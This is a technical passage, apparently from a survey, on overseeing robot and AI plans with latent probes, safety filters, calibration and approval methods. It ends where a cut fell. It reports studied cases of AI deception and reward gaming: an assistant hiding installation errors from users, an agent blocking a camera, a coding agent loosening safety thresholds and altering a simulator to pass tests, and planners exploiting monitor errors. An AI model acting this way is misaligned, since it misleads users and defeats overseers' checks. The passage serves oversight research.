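A reviewer often needs only one fact about a plan, such as whether a person will be in the robot's path. A probe, a small network trained to read one fact from another network's latent states, could supply it, even though nobody yet knows how to train a reporter that answers every question honestly. Researchers already use such probes on real robots to stop actions automatically. The same output could alert a human reviewer.

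### Training a probe

Suppose a warehouse robot plans its route with a world model. Engineers take recordings from its cameras and label each moment $y = 1$ if a person was in the path and $y = 0$ if not. They freeze the world model, so that fitting the probe can't change it, and encode the recordings as latent states. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the latent state by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

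$$p = \sigma(w^\top z + b)$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i s_{y_i}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

The factor $s$ makes up for the rarity of one label. If 50 of 1,000 examples show a person, engineers can set $s$ to 10 for those and about 0.53 for the rest, so that both groups count equally in training. The score then no longer estimates the real probability, because the probe was trained as if a person were in the path half the time. The engineers therefore have to choose the alarm threshold separately, using recordings the probe didn't train on.

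Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi (2026), in *ContactGuard*, built a probe of this kind for a two-armed robot that grasps cups, boxes, pencils and towels. They labelled about 250 grasps of each type as successes or failures. Half a second before the gripper is due to close, the world model predicts 30 latent states under the planned actions. The probe scores the last of these, which is the predicted state half a second after closure, and a high score makes the robot abort. The calculation takes 22 milliseconds. In 50 live attempts to grasp a cup, the researchers had the robot pause at each alarm and then continue instead of aborting, so that they could see whether the grasp failed. The probe flagged 22 of the 25 failures and 2 of the 25 successes.

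They also gave similar probes less information. The scores below measure how well each probe ranks failures above successes, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Input to the probe | Cup | Box | Pencil | Towel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current latent state | 0.829 | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.862 |
| Current latent state and planned actions | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.833 | 0.898 |
| Predicted latent state | 0.960 | 0.966 | 0.930 | 0.904 |

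The prediction helped a lot with cups and pencils, but with boxes and towels it added almost nothing beyond what the planned actions already revealed. In another test, the researchers kept the camera images from a successful grasp but swapped in the actions from a failed one. The failure score rose in 64% to 94% of cases, depending on the object, so the probe responds to the plan.

Zheng and colleagues trained their probe on predicted latent states, labeled with what actually happened. As with the decoder in *Mind the Gap*, this makes the output more accurate but less faithful to what the world model predicted. The alternative is to train the probe on encodings of real images and then apply it to predicted states, but these may differ from anything it was trained on.

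A probe can also detect an event reliably in real images and still miss it in a rollout. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A probe on encoded camera images recognised spills with 99.4% accuracy once they had happened. But when the bottle was full, the camera-only system predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. No image showed whether the bottle was full. When the robot also had a touch sensor on its finger, the system predicted so low a chance for only one such sequence.

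A rollout sometimes omits a harm even when the evidence for it is visible. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested three driving models on 100 scenes that ended in real collisions. Even when the prediction started half a second before impact, the models mostly predicted no collision, so even a perfect probe on those rollouts would have indicated a safe drive.

### Rare harms and false alarms

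ContactGuard's 22 correct alarms out of 24 look impressive partly because half the grasps failed. Harmful plans should be much rarer. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 95% of harmful plans and 2% of harmless ones. Then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.045$$

Out of 100,000 plans, the probe catches 95 harmful ones, misses 5 and raises 1,998 false alarms, so only about 4.5% of its alarms are real. The reviewer can still skip 98% of the plans. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A second probe with the same error rates would raise the share of real alarms to 69% if its errors were independent, but two probes that read the same latent state probably share many errors.

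Ordinary accuracy is also misleading when harms are rare. In another of Kim and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to keep a pan of wax from overheating. A probe on camera images was right 87% of the time, mostly because the wax was usually safe. When safe and unsafe cases were weighted equally, its accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% from guessing.

One way to set the threshold is conformal calibration, which limits the share of harmful actions that get through. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, explain it for robots. Engineers collect $n$ harmful examples that the probe hasn't trained on, rank their scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at number

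$$k = \lfloor \delta (n+1) \rfloor$$

With 598 examples and $\delta = 0.02$, the threshold is the 11th lowest score. A new harmful action from the same distribution then has at most a 2% chance of passing. The method needs at least 49 recorded harms for a 2% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. Collecting that many examples of spilled rice is easy, but collecting that many of injured people is unacceptable unless a simulator can supply them.

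This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so even a bad probe can meet it by flagging nearly everything. Kim and colleagues calibrated their bottle-tilting robot to let through about 12% of spills, and it let through 14% of them with or without the touch sensor. But when the bottle was empty, so pouring was harmless, the camera-only version allowed 18% of pours, while the version with touch allowed 60%.

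### Prediction heads

A prediction head is also a small network that reads one consequence from the latent state, but developers train it together with the world model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{world model}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}}$$

The second term trains the encoder to keep information about the harm, which a probe fitted afterwards can't do. *SafeDreamer* (2023) describes an agent whose head predicts a safety cost, a number that records unsafe events. Giving rare unsafe events more weight in training seemed to help. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), on self-driving cars, uses separate heads for reward, cost, the probability of being safe, and whether the episode will continue. But with this approach, developers must choose the consequences in advance, and to add one later they must retrain the model the agent plans with.

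A head can also summarise a longer stretch of the future. A general value function estimates the discounted total of any chosen signal, as an ordinary value function does for reward:

$$v(z_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k c_{t+k}\Big]$$

If $c$ is 1 whenever a person is in the path, $v$ estimates how much of the near future the robot will spend with someone in its way. Other versions stop counting at the first violation, so the result measures risk. These numbers are hard for a reviewer to interpret. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain collision ten steps ahead scores $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, the same as a 35% chance of a collision right now. The estimate also assumes a particular policy for later actions and is wrong if the robot does something else.

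### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use a probe to work out whether a robot can still avoid failure. They first train a failure classifier, $\ell(z)$, on labelled images, so that it is positive for safe states and negative for failures. They then learn a value function inside the world model:

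$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\hat z'$ is the predicted next latent state. A negative $V$ means the model predicts that the robot will fail whatever it does. The filter predicts the result of each proposed action and switches to a learned fallback policy if $V$ would drop too low.

In simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one 28-step recording, the classifier detected failure only in the last image, when the red blocks had fallen, but $V$ was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs in which a block toppled from 36% to 20%, while a filter based on a discounted risk estimate reduced it to 28%. When the researchers made that second filter stricter, the share fell to 22%, but the robot never lifted the green block in 70%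 of runs.

They also tested their filter on a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. It reduced spills by 64% for a policy trained on grasps that tend to spill sweets. Some spills still happened, but most were small.

The researchers trained the classifier at the same time as the world model in the block task but after it in the Skittles task, so their results don't show which design is better. Mootz and colleagues compared these two designs and a third, in which a separate encoder reads the camera image and learns only from the safety labels. A planner had to steer a ball through a maze containing one randomly placed block, whose position only the camera could show. All three filters had a 2% limit on missed collisions.

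| | Probe on the planner's latent states | Head trained with the world model | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Block collisions missed | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Paired scenes told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The paired scenes differed only in where the block was, so the same action was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The planner's latent states kept almost no information about the block, and training with labels barely helped. One likely reason is that the block caused only a small share of the collisions, so the encoder could learn most of the labels without representing it. The overall miss rate was about 2% even though the first filter missed 15% of block collisions, so the block can have caused at most about an eighth of all collisions. A guarantee about the average miss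 rate can therefore hide a much higher rate for one kind of harm.

The separate encoder clearly performed best in this study, although its filter allowed more wall collisions. The study covers only one maze and one world model. Like a separate video model, the encoder can't show a reviewer what the planner's own model predicted.

Richer training data can help more than a label did in the maze. Kim and colleagues' camera-only filter for the wax failed to lift the pan in 85% of trials. They then trained the world model to predict thermal images as well as colour ones, with only colour images as input. The new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often earlier than necessary because the colour images still didn't reveal the temperature.

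Most of these filters use a definition of failure that is set during training. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that can accept, while the robot is in use, an image of an outcome to avoid, so a reviewer could add a new prohibition without retraining the filter.

### From easy cases to hard ones

People can label easy cases, but they need probes most for the hard ones. Two studies from 2023 tested whether language model probes trained on easy cases also work on hard ones.

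*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* presents four text datasets. In one, short Python programs add objects to a vault and remove them, and three measurements check whether the vault holds a diamond. A language model learns to predict the measurements. No easy program removes the diamond while leaving all three measurements positive, but some hard ones do. A good detector has to rank programs that keep the diamond above those that only appear to, without training on any labels that distinguish them.

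Four techniques beat simple baselines on the vault. Another dataset consisted of stories about an AI that had to earn a certain profit and sometimes faked the evidence instead. Some detectors trained on easy stories did worse than chance, ranking faked profits above real ones. The best technique on this dataset used disagreement between measurements. If a bank's website shows the profit but a phone call to the bank doesn't confirm it, someone may have tampered with one of the measurements. A probe can learn to recognise such cases, then look for similar signs where all the measurements agree. No technique made much progress on the fourth dataset, which was about whether computer programs were correct.

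*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) used the earlier, two-name version of Johnston and colleagues' test. Its 96 models answered correctly for Alice and made systematic errors for Bob. In addition problems, for example, they accepted a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. On the same ranking scale as before, probes trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 on hard questions, and probes trained on correct answers to hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easiest questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hardest ones, recovering about 75% of the difference between those two scores. When difficulty didn't change, the best probe recovered 89%.

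This is encouraging, but on Alice's questions the correct answer is also the answer the model will give, so the training data can't determine which of the two a probe learns. On Bob's questions, probes on the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes tracked Bob's error. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines this ambiguity further. It also cites a 2026 result in which a change of writing style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance accuracy, although training on varied styles restored near-perfect detection. Probes on a robot's model may similarly need training recordings from many buildings and lighting conditions.

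*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tests something closer to predicting consequences. A language model had to judge where an ant would end up after a series of moves on a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's own preference between answers. On paths too long for the model to follow internally, the probe scored 0.58. A probe can't read a consequence that the network never computed, which may also limit what a reviewer can learn from a probe about the end of a long plan.

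Probes need to beat simpler methods to be worth using, and they don't always. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to hint at a secret word without stating it. Methods that examined the model's internals found the word, but so did methods that used only its outputs. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), however, the best probe for each agent flagged more steps after sabotage had begun than a monitor based on another language model did, at a 1% false alarm rate. These probes detect falsehood, not physical consequences, so the result is only indirect evidence about robots.

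### Facts the planner doesn't use

A planner may make little use of a fact that is easy to read from its latent states, as Hu and colleagues noted. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares four versions of a world model on the block-pushing task PushT. Linear probes explained 89% or 90% of the variation in the true state for all four versions, but the versions' success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

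The probe can still be useful for review. For example, if the objective ignores people, the probe can reveal that a person is in the robot's path. But the reading can't show that the planner will avoid people, or explain why it chose a route. To find out, researchers would have to change that part of the latent state and see whether the plan changes. Mallen and colleagues ran a similar test on language models and found that the directions identified by two kinds of probe can differ greatly in how much they affect the output.

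A probe can also score well because of its own ability to learn, so *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compares each probe with a control trained on randomly shuffled labels.

### Harms that nobody can label

People can't reliably label a consequence they don't recognise, and training on their mistaken labels would favour a human simulator over a direct translator. An instrument can sometimes supply the labels instead. Kim and colleagues used a thermal camera to label overheated wax automatically, but someone has to know what to measure. Conformal calibration doesn't help either, because it needs recorded examples of the harm.

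*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses uncertainty as a substitute for missing labels. Several networks predict the next latent state, and the filter treats strong disagreement between them as a possible failure. Checking whether the predicted state looks familiar isn't enough, because the model can predict a normal-looking state that the system couldn't have reached. In one example, a simulated car drove into a kind of danger absent from the training data, and the world model predicted an impossible jump to a safe place.

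In a simulated task of pulling a block from a stack, the robot failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent safety filter and 20% with the new one. However, the new filter overrode the robot about five times as often as the ordinary one. Like mechanistic anomaly detection, it can also flag harmless new plans, so a person would still have to investigate.

### Plans that exploit a probe's errors

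An ordinary safety filter also searches for actions that its own classifier will rate as safe. Seo and colleagues found that such a filter's fallback policy could propose unfamiliar, unsafe actions because the system overestimated their safety. Putting a probe's score into a planner's objective creates the same danger, because the search rewards plans that avoid detection as well as plans that avoid the harm.

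Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this with an ordinary goal score, using a planner that had to move an agent through a door between two rooms. Its plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search but only 39% after 30, although the world model predicted that the later plans would end closer to the goal. The planner had replaced plans that worked with plans whose results the model overestimated. The predicted final states also looked realistic, and scores based on the predictions ranked failed plans against successful ones at close to chance (0.47 to 0.56). A probe that reads only these predictions may well miss the failures.

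Tian and colleagues' remedy is to check whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. A small network estimates the total movement command needed to get from each predicted state to the next, and the planner penalises plans whose actions differ from that estimate. This raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. The planner was optimising against this check too, so optimisation doesn't defeat every readout. But an attacker with direct access to a network may be much better at defeating readouts than the planner was. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cites an attack that reduced probes' detection rate to zero while preserving the harmful behaviour.

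Keeping the probe out of the objective reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it if the planner can try again after each veto. If a probe misses 5% of harmful plans at random and the planner proposes 20 new harmful ones, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover this case, because the planner's proposals don't come from the same distribution as the calibration examples. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave planned ones to future work. Stopping at the first veto and calling a person would prevent repeated attempts, but at the error rates in the earlier example, about 21 of every 22 calls would be false alarms.

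## What happens when plans are selected for human approval

A planner that searches for plans a probe will pass can exploit the probe's errors, and the same can happen when human judgment determines which plan is chosen. People rarely score thousands of plans by hand, so in methods such as ReQueST, a network learns to predict a person's judgments and the planner searches for the plan the network scores highest. In other systems, the planner could keep proposing plans until someone accepts one. In both cases, the plan is chosen because it was rated highly, and part of that rating is probably due to error.

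### The optimiser's curse

A reviewer's score for a plan has three parts:

$$S = V + M + J$$

$V$ is the value of what would really happen. The model error, $M$, is the value of the predicted result minus $V$. The judgment error, $J$, is the reviewer's score minus the value of the predicted result. Suppose a plan's $V$ is 2, but the world model fails to predict a spill, so the predicted result is worth 5. If the reviewer gives that result a score of 6, $M$ is 3 and $J$ is 1.

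Even if both errors average zero over all plans, they won't average zero for the plan with the highest score, because errors in a plan's favour help it to win. Smith and Winkler studied this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect weakens as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the paper first reported. According to a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007, when the true values are one unit apart, the highest estimate exceeds its option's true value by an average of 0.54, not 0.22. At three units apart, the average excess is only 0.07.

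A blog post with the same title, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), points out that the highest-scoring option may still be the best bet even when the estimate of its value is wrong. That error is a problem for human review because the reviewer has to decide whether a plan is good enough to carry out, as well as whether it beats the alternatives.

The effect grows with the number of plans. Let the true value and the total error, $E = M + J$, both follow a standard normal distribution. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the best of 1,000 scores averages $3.24 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of a score is real. When the averages are zero, it is

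$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

The two variances are equal here, so half of the 4.6 is error and the winning plan is worth about 2.3. With no errors in the scores, the search would have found a plan worth 3.2.

If the world model and the reviewer contribute equally to the error, each adds about 1.15 to the winning score. Even if the reviewer never misjudged a predicted result, the value of the chosen plan would rise only from 2.3 to 2.6, because the search would still favor plans that the world model mistakenly predicts will turn out well.

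Search also undermines a fixed standard for approval. Suppose the reviewer approves any plan that scores above 3. Only 1.7% of random plans would pass, so the reviewer would look strict in a trial on random plans. But a pool of 1,000 plans contains about 17 that would pass, and a planner that searches for them will almost always find one.

### Rare fakes and heavy-tailed errors

In this example, the winning plan is still better than most. The outlook is worse if a few plans have enormous errors. Say that 1 plan in 1,000 fakes an excellent result, perhaps by blocking a camera. A pool of $n$ plans contains at least one fake with probability

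$$1 - 0.999^n$$

If one plan in 1,000 is a fake, the chance that a set includes at least one fake is 1% for 10 plans and 63% for 1,000. A fake that scores 8 will nearly always beat the honest plans, since the best of them scores 4.6 on average. Testing the reviewer on 100 random plans probably wouldn't reveal this problem, because about nine in ten such samples would contain no fakes.

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A standard normal error exceeds 6 only about once in a billion draws, so a very high score usually comes from a fairly large value plus a fairly large error, which is much likelier than one huge error. If errors are heavy-tailed but true values are still normal, a very high score usually comes from one huge error, and past a certain point a higher score indicates a bigger error rather than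 a better plan. For example, suppose the probability density of an error of size $x$ falls only as $1/x^4$ when $x$ is large. A plan that scores 10 then has a true value of about 0.4 on average, and a plan that scores 100 has a true value of about 0.04.

Nobody has measured how heavy-tailed the errors are when people review robot plans. Blur in a decoded picture probably causes many small errors, while a fake picture in front of the camera causes a rare but very large one.

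### Overoptimised reward models

The best measurements of this kind of selection come from language models. Gao and colleagues worked with models from the GPT-3 generation. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, and trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the result with the gold model.

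The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell. When the method was best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy likes most, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised behaviour has moved from the original model's. For $n = 1{,}000$, $d$ is about 2.4. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and then tested it on values up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

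Normally distributed errors like those in the worked example would shrink the gain but never turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues think the fall came mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem. However, the experiments treated the gold model's judgments as the truth, so they measured only the errors a network makes when it copies someone's judgment. They didn't include the reviewer's own errors, such as mistaking a hand in front of an object for a grasp, which would add to the network's.

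Some newer methods train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same rise and fall still appears. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. In their theoretical model, the values of the options are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average gain, $\Delta$, can't exceed

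$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is now the number of human comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of the compared options that are relevant to a new decision. However extensive the search, the average gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 relevant comparisons and 5.4 with a million.

The model leaves out generalisation by assuming that a comparison gives no information about options nobody compared. Even so, the predicted growth with the square root of $\log M$ fitted experiments well. These used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidate answers. The practical advice is to let $K$ grow in step with $\log(pM)$. For best-of-$n$, this means the number of candidates should be roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons.

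### Reviewers who see only part of what happens

More feedback doesn't help if every reviewer misses the same thing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed evaluators who give unlimited feedback and compare results consistently, but see only part of the situation.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software. The user sees only a log, and the assistant can suppress error messages in it. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a reported failure −5, a concealed failure −6, and not trying 0. Trying is then worth 0.5 points on average if the assistant leaves errors visible and 0 if it suppresses them.

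When the log mentions no installation, the user has to guess whether the assistant skipped the job or hid a failure. A trusting user who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10% values the empty log at −0.6. To this user, suppressing errors appears to be worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-0.6) = 2.7$, far more than the open attempt, so training on their feedback teaches the assistant to hide errors. Honesty is the better strategy only if the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six.

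The general result concerns two policies. One, $\pi^*$, is truly the best but doesn't look the best. The other, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$, looks the best but isn't. Let $J(\pi)$ now be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value it appears to have. $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ are the average amounts by which evaluators overestimate and underestimate its results. By definition,

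$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi)$$

Compared with $\pi^*$, $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so the left side is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. The right side must be larger too, so evaluators must overestimate $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ more than $\pi^*$, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent gives up real value to make a better impression.

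More suspicion from the user doesn't fully solve the problem, because it can lead to overjustification, where an agent does the job in a way the user likes less in order to show that it was done. For example, a successful software installation might print no message by default. If the user suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to produce long logs that the user would rather not read. A robot might similarly learn to carry a mug by a slow route that stays in full view of the camera.

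The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is, and it assumes that the evaluators' observations are accurate. Reviewers of a plan preview also face the world model's errors, because the preview can be wrong about what the camera will record. However, the problem would disappear for an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how the agent chooses its actions. A reviewer who knows that a plan was selected for looking good has a reason to trust its appearance less.

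Developers could instead account for the evaluators' limited view. If developers know what evaluators believe when they see each log, they can treat feedback as a judgment of what evaluators think happened, rather than what did happen. In four small tests where ordinary training failed, this correction led to the action that was actually best in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

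The correction can't recover a preference if the feedback contains no information about it. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the feedback doesn't show how much the user minds the suppression. Some objectives that fit the feedback perfectly still reward hiding errors.

A follow-up by Lang and Forré (2025), *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, makes the idea more realistic by describing people's beliefs about features of a situation, such as whether the robot is holding the ball, since people don't form beliefs about every detail. If developers know that a person believed the ball was in the robot's hand, they can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. The ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs across all observations vary enough to separate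 every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to estimate these beliefs, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

### Plans that exploit the world model

A search for high scores selects for $M$ as well as $J$. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, a 2026 conference paper by Liu, Peng and colleagues, uses the term "knowledge boundary" for the limit of the region where a world model's predictions are reliable. Beyond it, rollouts may show implausible events and rewards that don't exist. An agent that learns from these rollouts gets worse and then collects less useful data, so the world model trained on that data gets worse too.

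Their remedy, like the uncertainty-aware safety filter of Seo and colleagues, treats strong disagreement between several networks as a warning. Disagreement normally grows as a rollout gets longer, so the method compares the disagreement at each step with the usual level for that step. It excludes a rollout from training if too many of its steps exceed their thresholds. The method also rewards the agent for visiting places where the networks disagree, which supplies the data the world model lacks.

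The method improved driving in the CARLA simulator, but not on every measure.

| | DreamerV3 | With exploration bonus and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 375 | 476 |
| Distance driven (metres) | 391 | 502 |
| Crash intensity (lower is better) | 2449 | 3064 |

Crash intensity rose by 25%, about as much as the distance driven. The agent earned more reward but was no safer per metre, so filtering out unreliable rollouts does not necessarily filter out dangerous ones.

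LePlanner, the controller described earlier, shows more directly how a planner can choose actions unlike those in its recorded data. Bansal and colleagues trained it by adjusting its planned actions to reduce the predicted distance to the goal. A separate model had learned which short blocks of actions were typical of the recorded data in each situation. Training penalized any block less typical than 95% of the recorded ones, but this penalty contributed only about 1% of the training loss.

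When the researchers removed the penalty, the share of unfamiliar blocks rose from 18.7% to 65.2%. Even with the penalty, the share was almost four times the 5% that the threshold allows for recorded actions. Success on the block-pushing task PushT barely differed, at 50% and 52% over 50 episodes, so a developer who tracked only the success rate would not have noticed that most of the planned actions lay outside the data behind the world model's predictions. The result doesn't show that the unfamiliar actions were harmful.

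### Fewer candidates and weaker optimisation

The simplest remedy is to search less. The next table continues the earlier example, with normally distributed values and errors and 1 fake in 1,000. In this example, a fake always gets the top score, but its true value is −10.

| Candidate plans | Average value of the winner if there is no fake | Chance of a fake | Average value overall |
|---|---|---|---|
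| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 1.4 | 3% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | −5.5 |

About 30 candidates would be best. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.5 to the value of a genuine winner but makes a fake more than six times as likely. To find the best number, a developer would need to know how common and how harmful the fakes are. The reviewer's scores wouldn't reveal it, because they keep rising as the pool grows.

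Theory supports the same pattern. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective based on outcomes does worse than one that acts without information. In the paper's example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid with an objective that counts outages and passed safety tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, so the results probably overstate how much people would have to specify.

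Marklund and colleagues also prove that limited optimisation can do better than none, even when the objective contains little information about what people want. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It shows that a suitable objective and limit exist, but not how to find them. Similarly, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that even a tiny mismatch with human values allows for a catastrophic objective, but not that training is likely to produce one.

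The number of candidates can also be a poor measure of optimisation. LePlanner makes only 20 one-step predictions per plan, compared with 45,000 for an ordinary search planner on the same tasks. Without the penalty, LePlanner still drifted into unfamiliar actions, because most of its optimisation happened during training. KL divergence has a similar weakness. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for a comparable gain, so a limit that suits one method may be wrong for another. In their experiments, penalising KL divergence worked much like stopping early and didn't improve the best gold score available at a given KL divergence.

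Fresh feedback may be more useful. Gao and colleagues estimate that if developers retrain the reward model $k$ times during training, the final gold score rises in proportion to $\log k$. They derived this estimate from their formula for reinforcement learning, not from an experiment. Retraining would correct the reward model's errors on outputs unlike its training data, but it wouldn't remove ordinary noise.

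### Penalties for uncertainty

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian: reduce each estimate towards the average, and reduce uncertain estimates more. Suppose plan A scores 4 with an error variance of 3, and plan B scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5. If true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the formula for the real part of a score gives

$$4 \times \frac{1}{1+3} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3 \times \frac{1}{1+0.5} = 2$$

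Plan B is now the better choice. If every plan had the same error variance, the correction would not change the ranking, but the reviewer would still learn from it that a plan scored at 4.6 is worth 2.3.

Penalizing the world model's uncertainty works only as well as that uncertainty is estimated. Networks trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes a wrong prediction look reliable. The penalty also does not prevent judgment errors. A world model may predict, correctly and with complete confidence, that a sheet of paper in front of the camera will hide a broken glass. To cover that case, developers would need to estimate how likely the reviewer is to be fooled.

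### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit what an agent can gain from fooling its overseer later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a$ that maximises its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects afterwards. In situation $s$, a MONA agent learns to maximise only

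$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action seems for the future. The overseer must judge the action without seeing what it leads to.

In one experiment, an agent in a grid world earns a reward for moving blocks into a hole in view of a camera. The designers want it to deliver one block, but an ordinary agent learns to obstruct the camera and then deliver two. Obstructing the camera earns no reward except through the later delivery, so a MONA agent has no incentive to do it unless the overseer approves of that step. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The MONA agent scored lower on the training reward but wrote better programs, as measured by separate high-quality tests.

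Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a single action can still deceive the overseer, and that the agent still has an incentive to make it do so. MONA removes one incentive for harmful plans but doesn't guarantee that the agent has no such plans from some other source. It may also reduce performance. The program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and a MONA agent would have little reason to learn such a move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, where they consider the risks limited.

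MONA is also hard to combine with plan previews. Its overseer can't reward an action for its actual outcome, but a preview shows the predicted outcome. In the grid world, a preview that included predicted rewards would correctly show that blocking the camera leads to a higher total. An overseer who judges by that total may approve the step instead of asking why the robot is putting a block in front of the lens. Reviewers who use both methods would therefore need to judge whether each action makes sense on its own, rather than approve it just because the predicted result scores well.

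## Whether an explicit world model makes an agent easier to inspect than a model-free policy

People can review predicted consequences only if the agent makes predictions. Many robots and game-playing programs use a model-free policy, which chooses actions without an explicit world model. If planning agents are much easier to inspect, that is a reason to build them even where a model-free policy performs equally well. They do seem easier to inspect, but this advantage depends on whether their actions follow from the predictions that people review.

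### Separate parts that people can question

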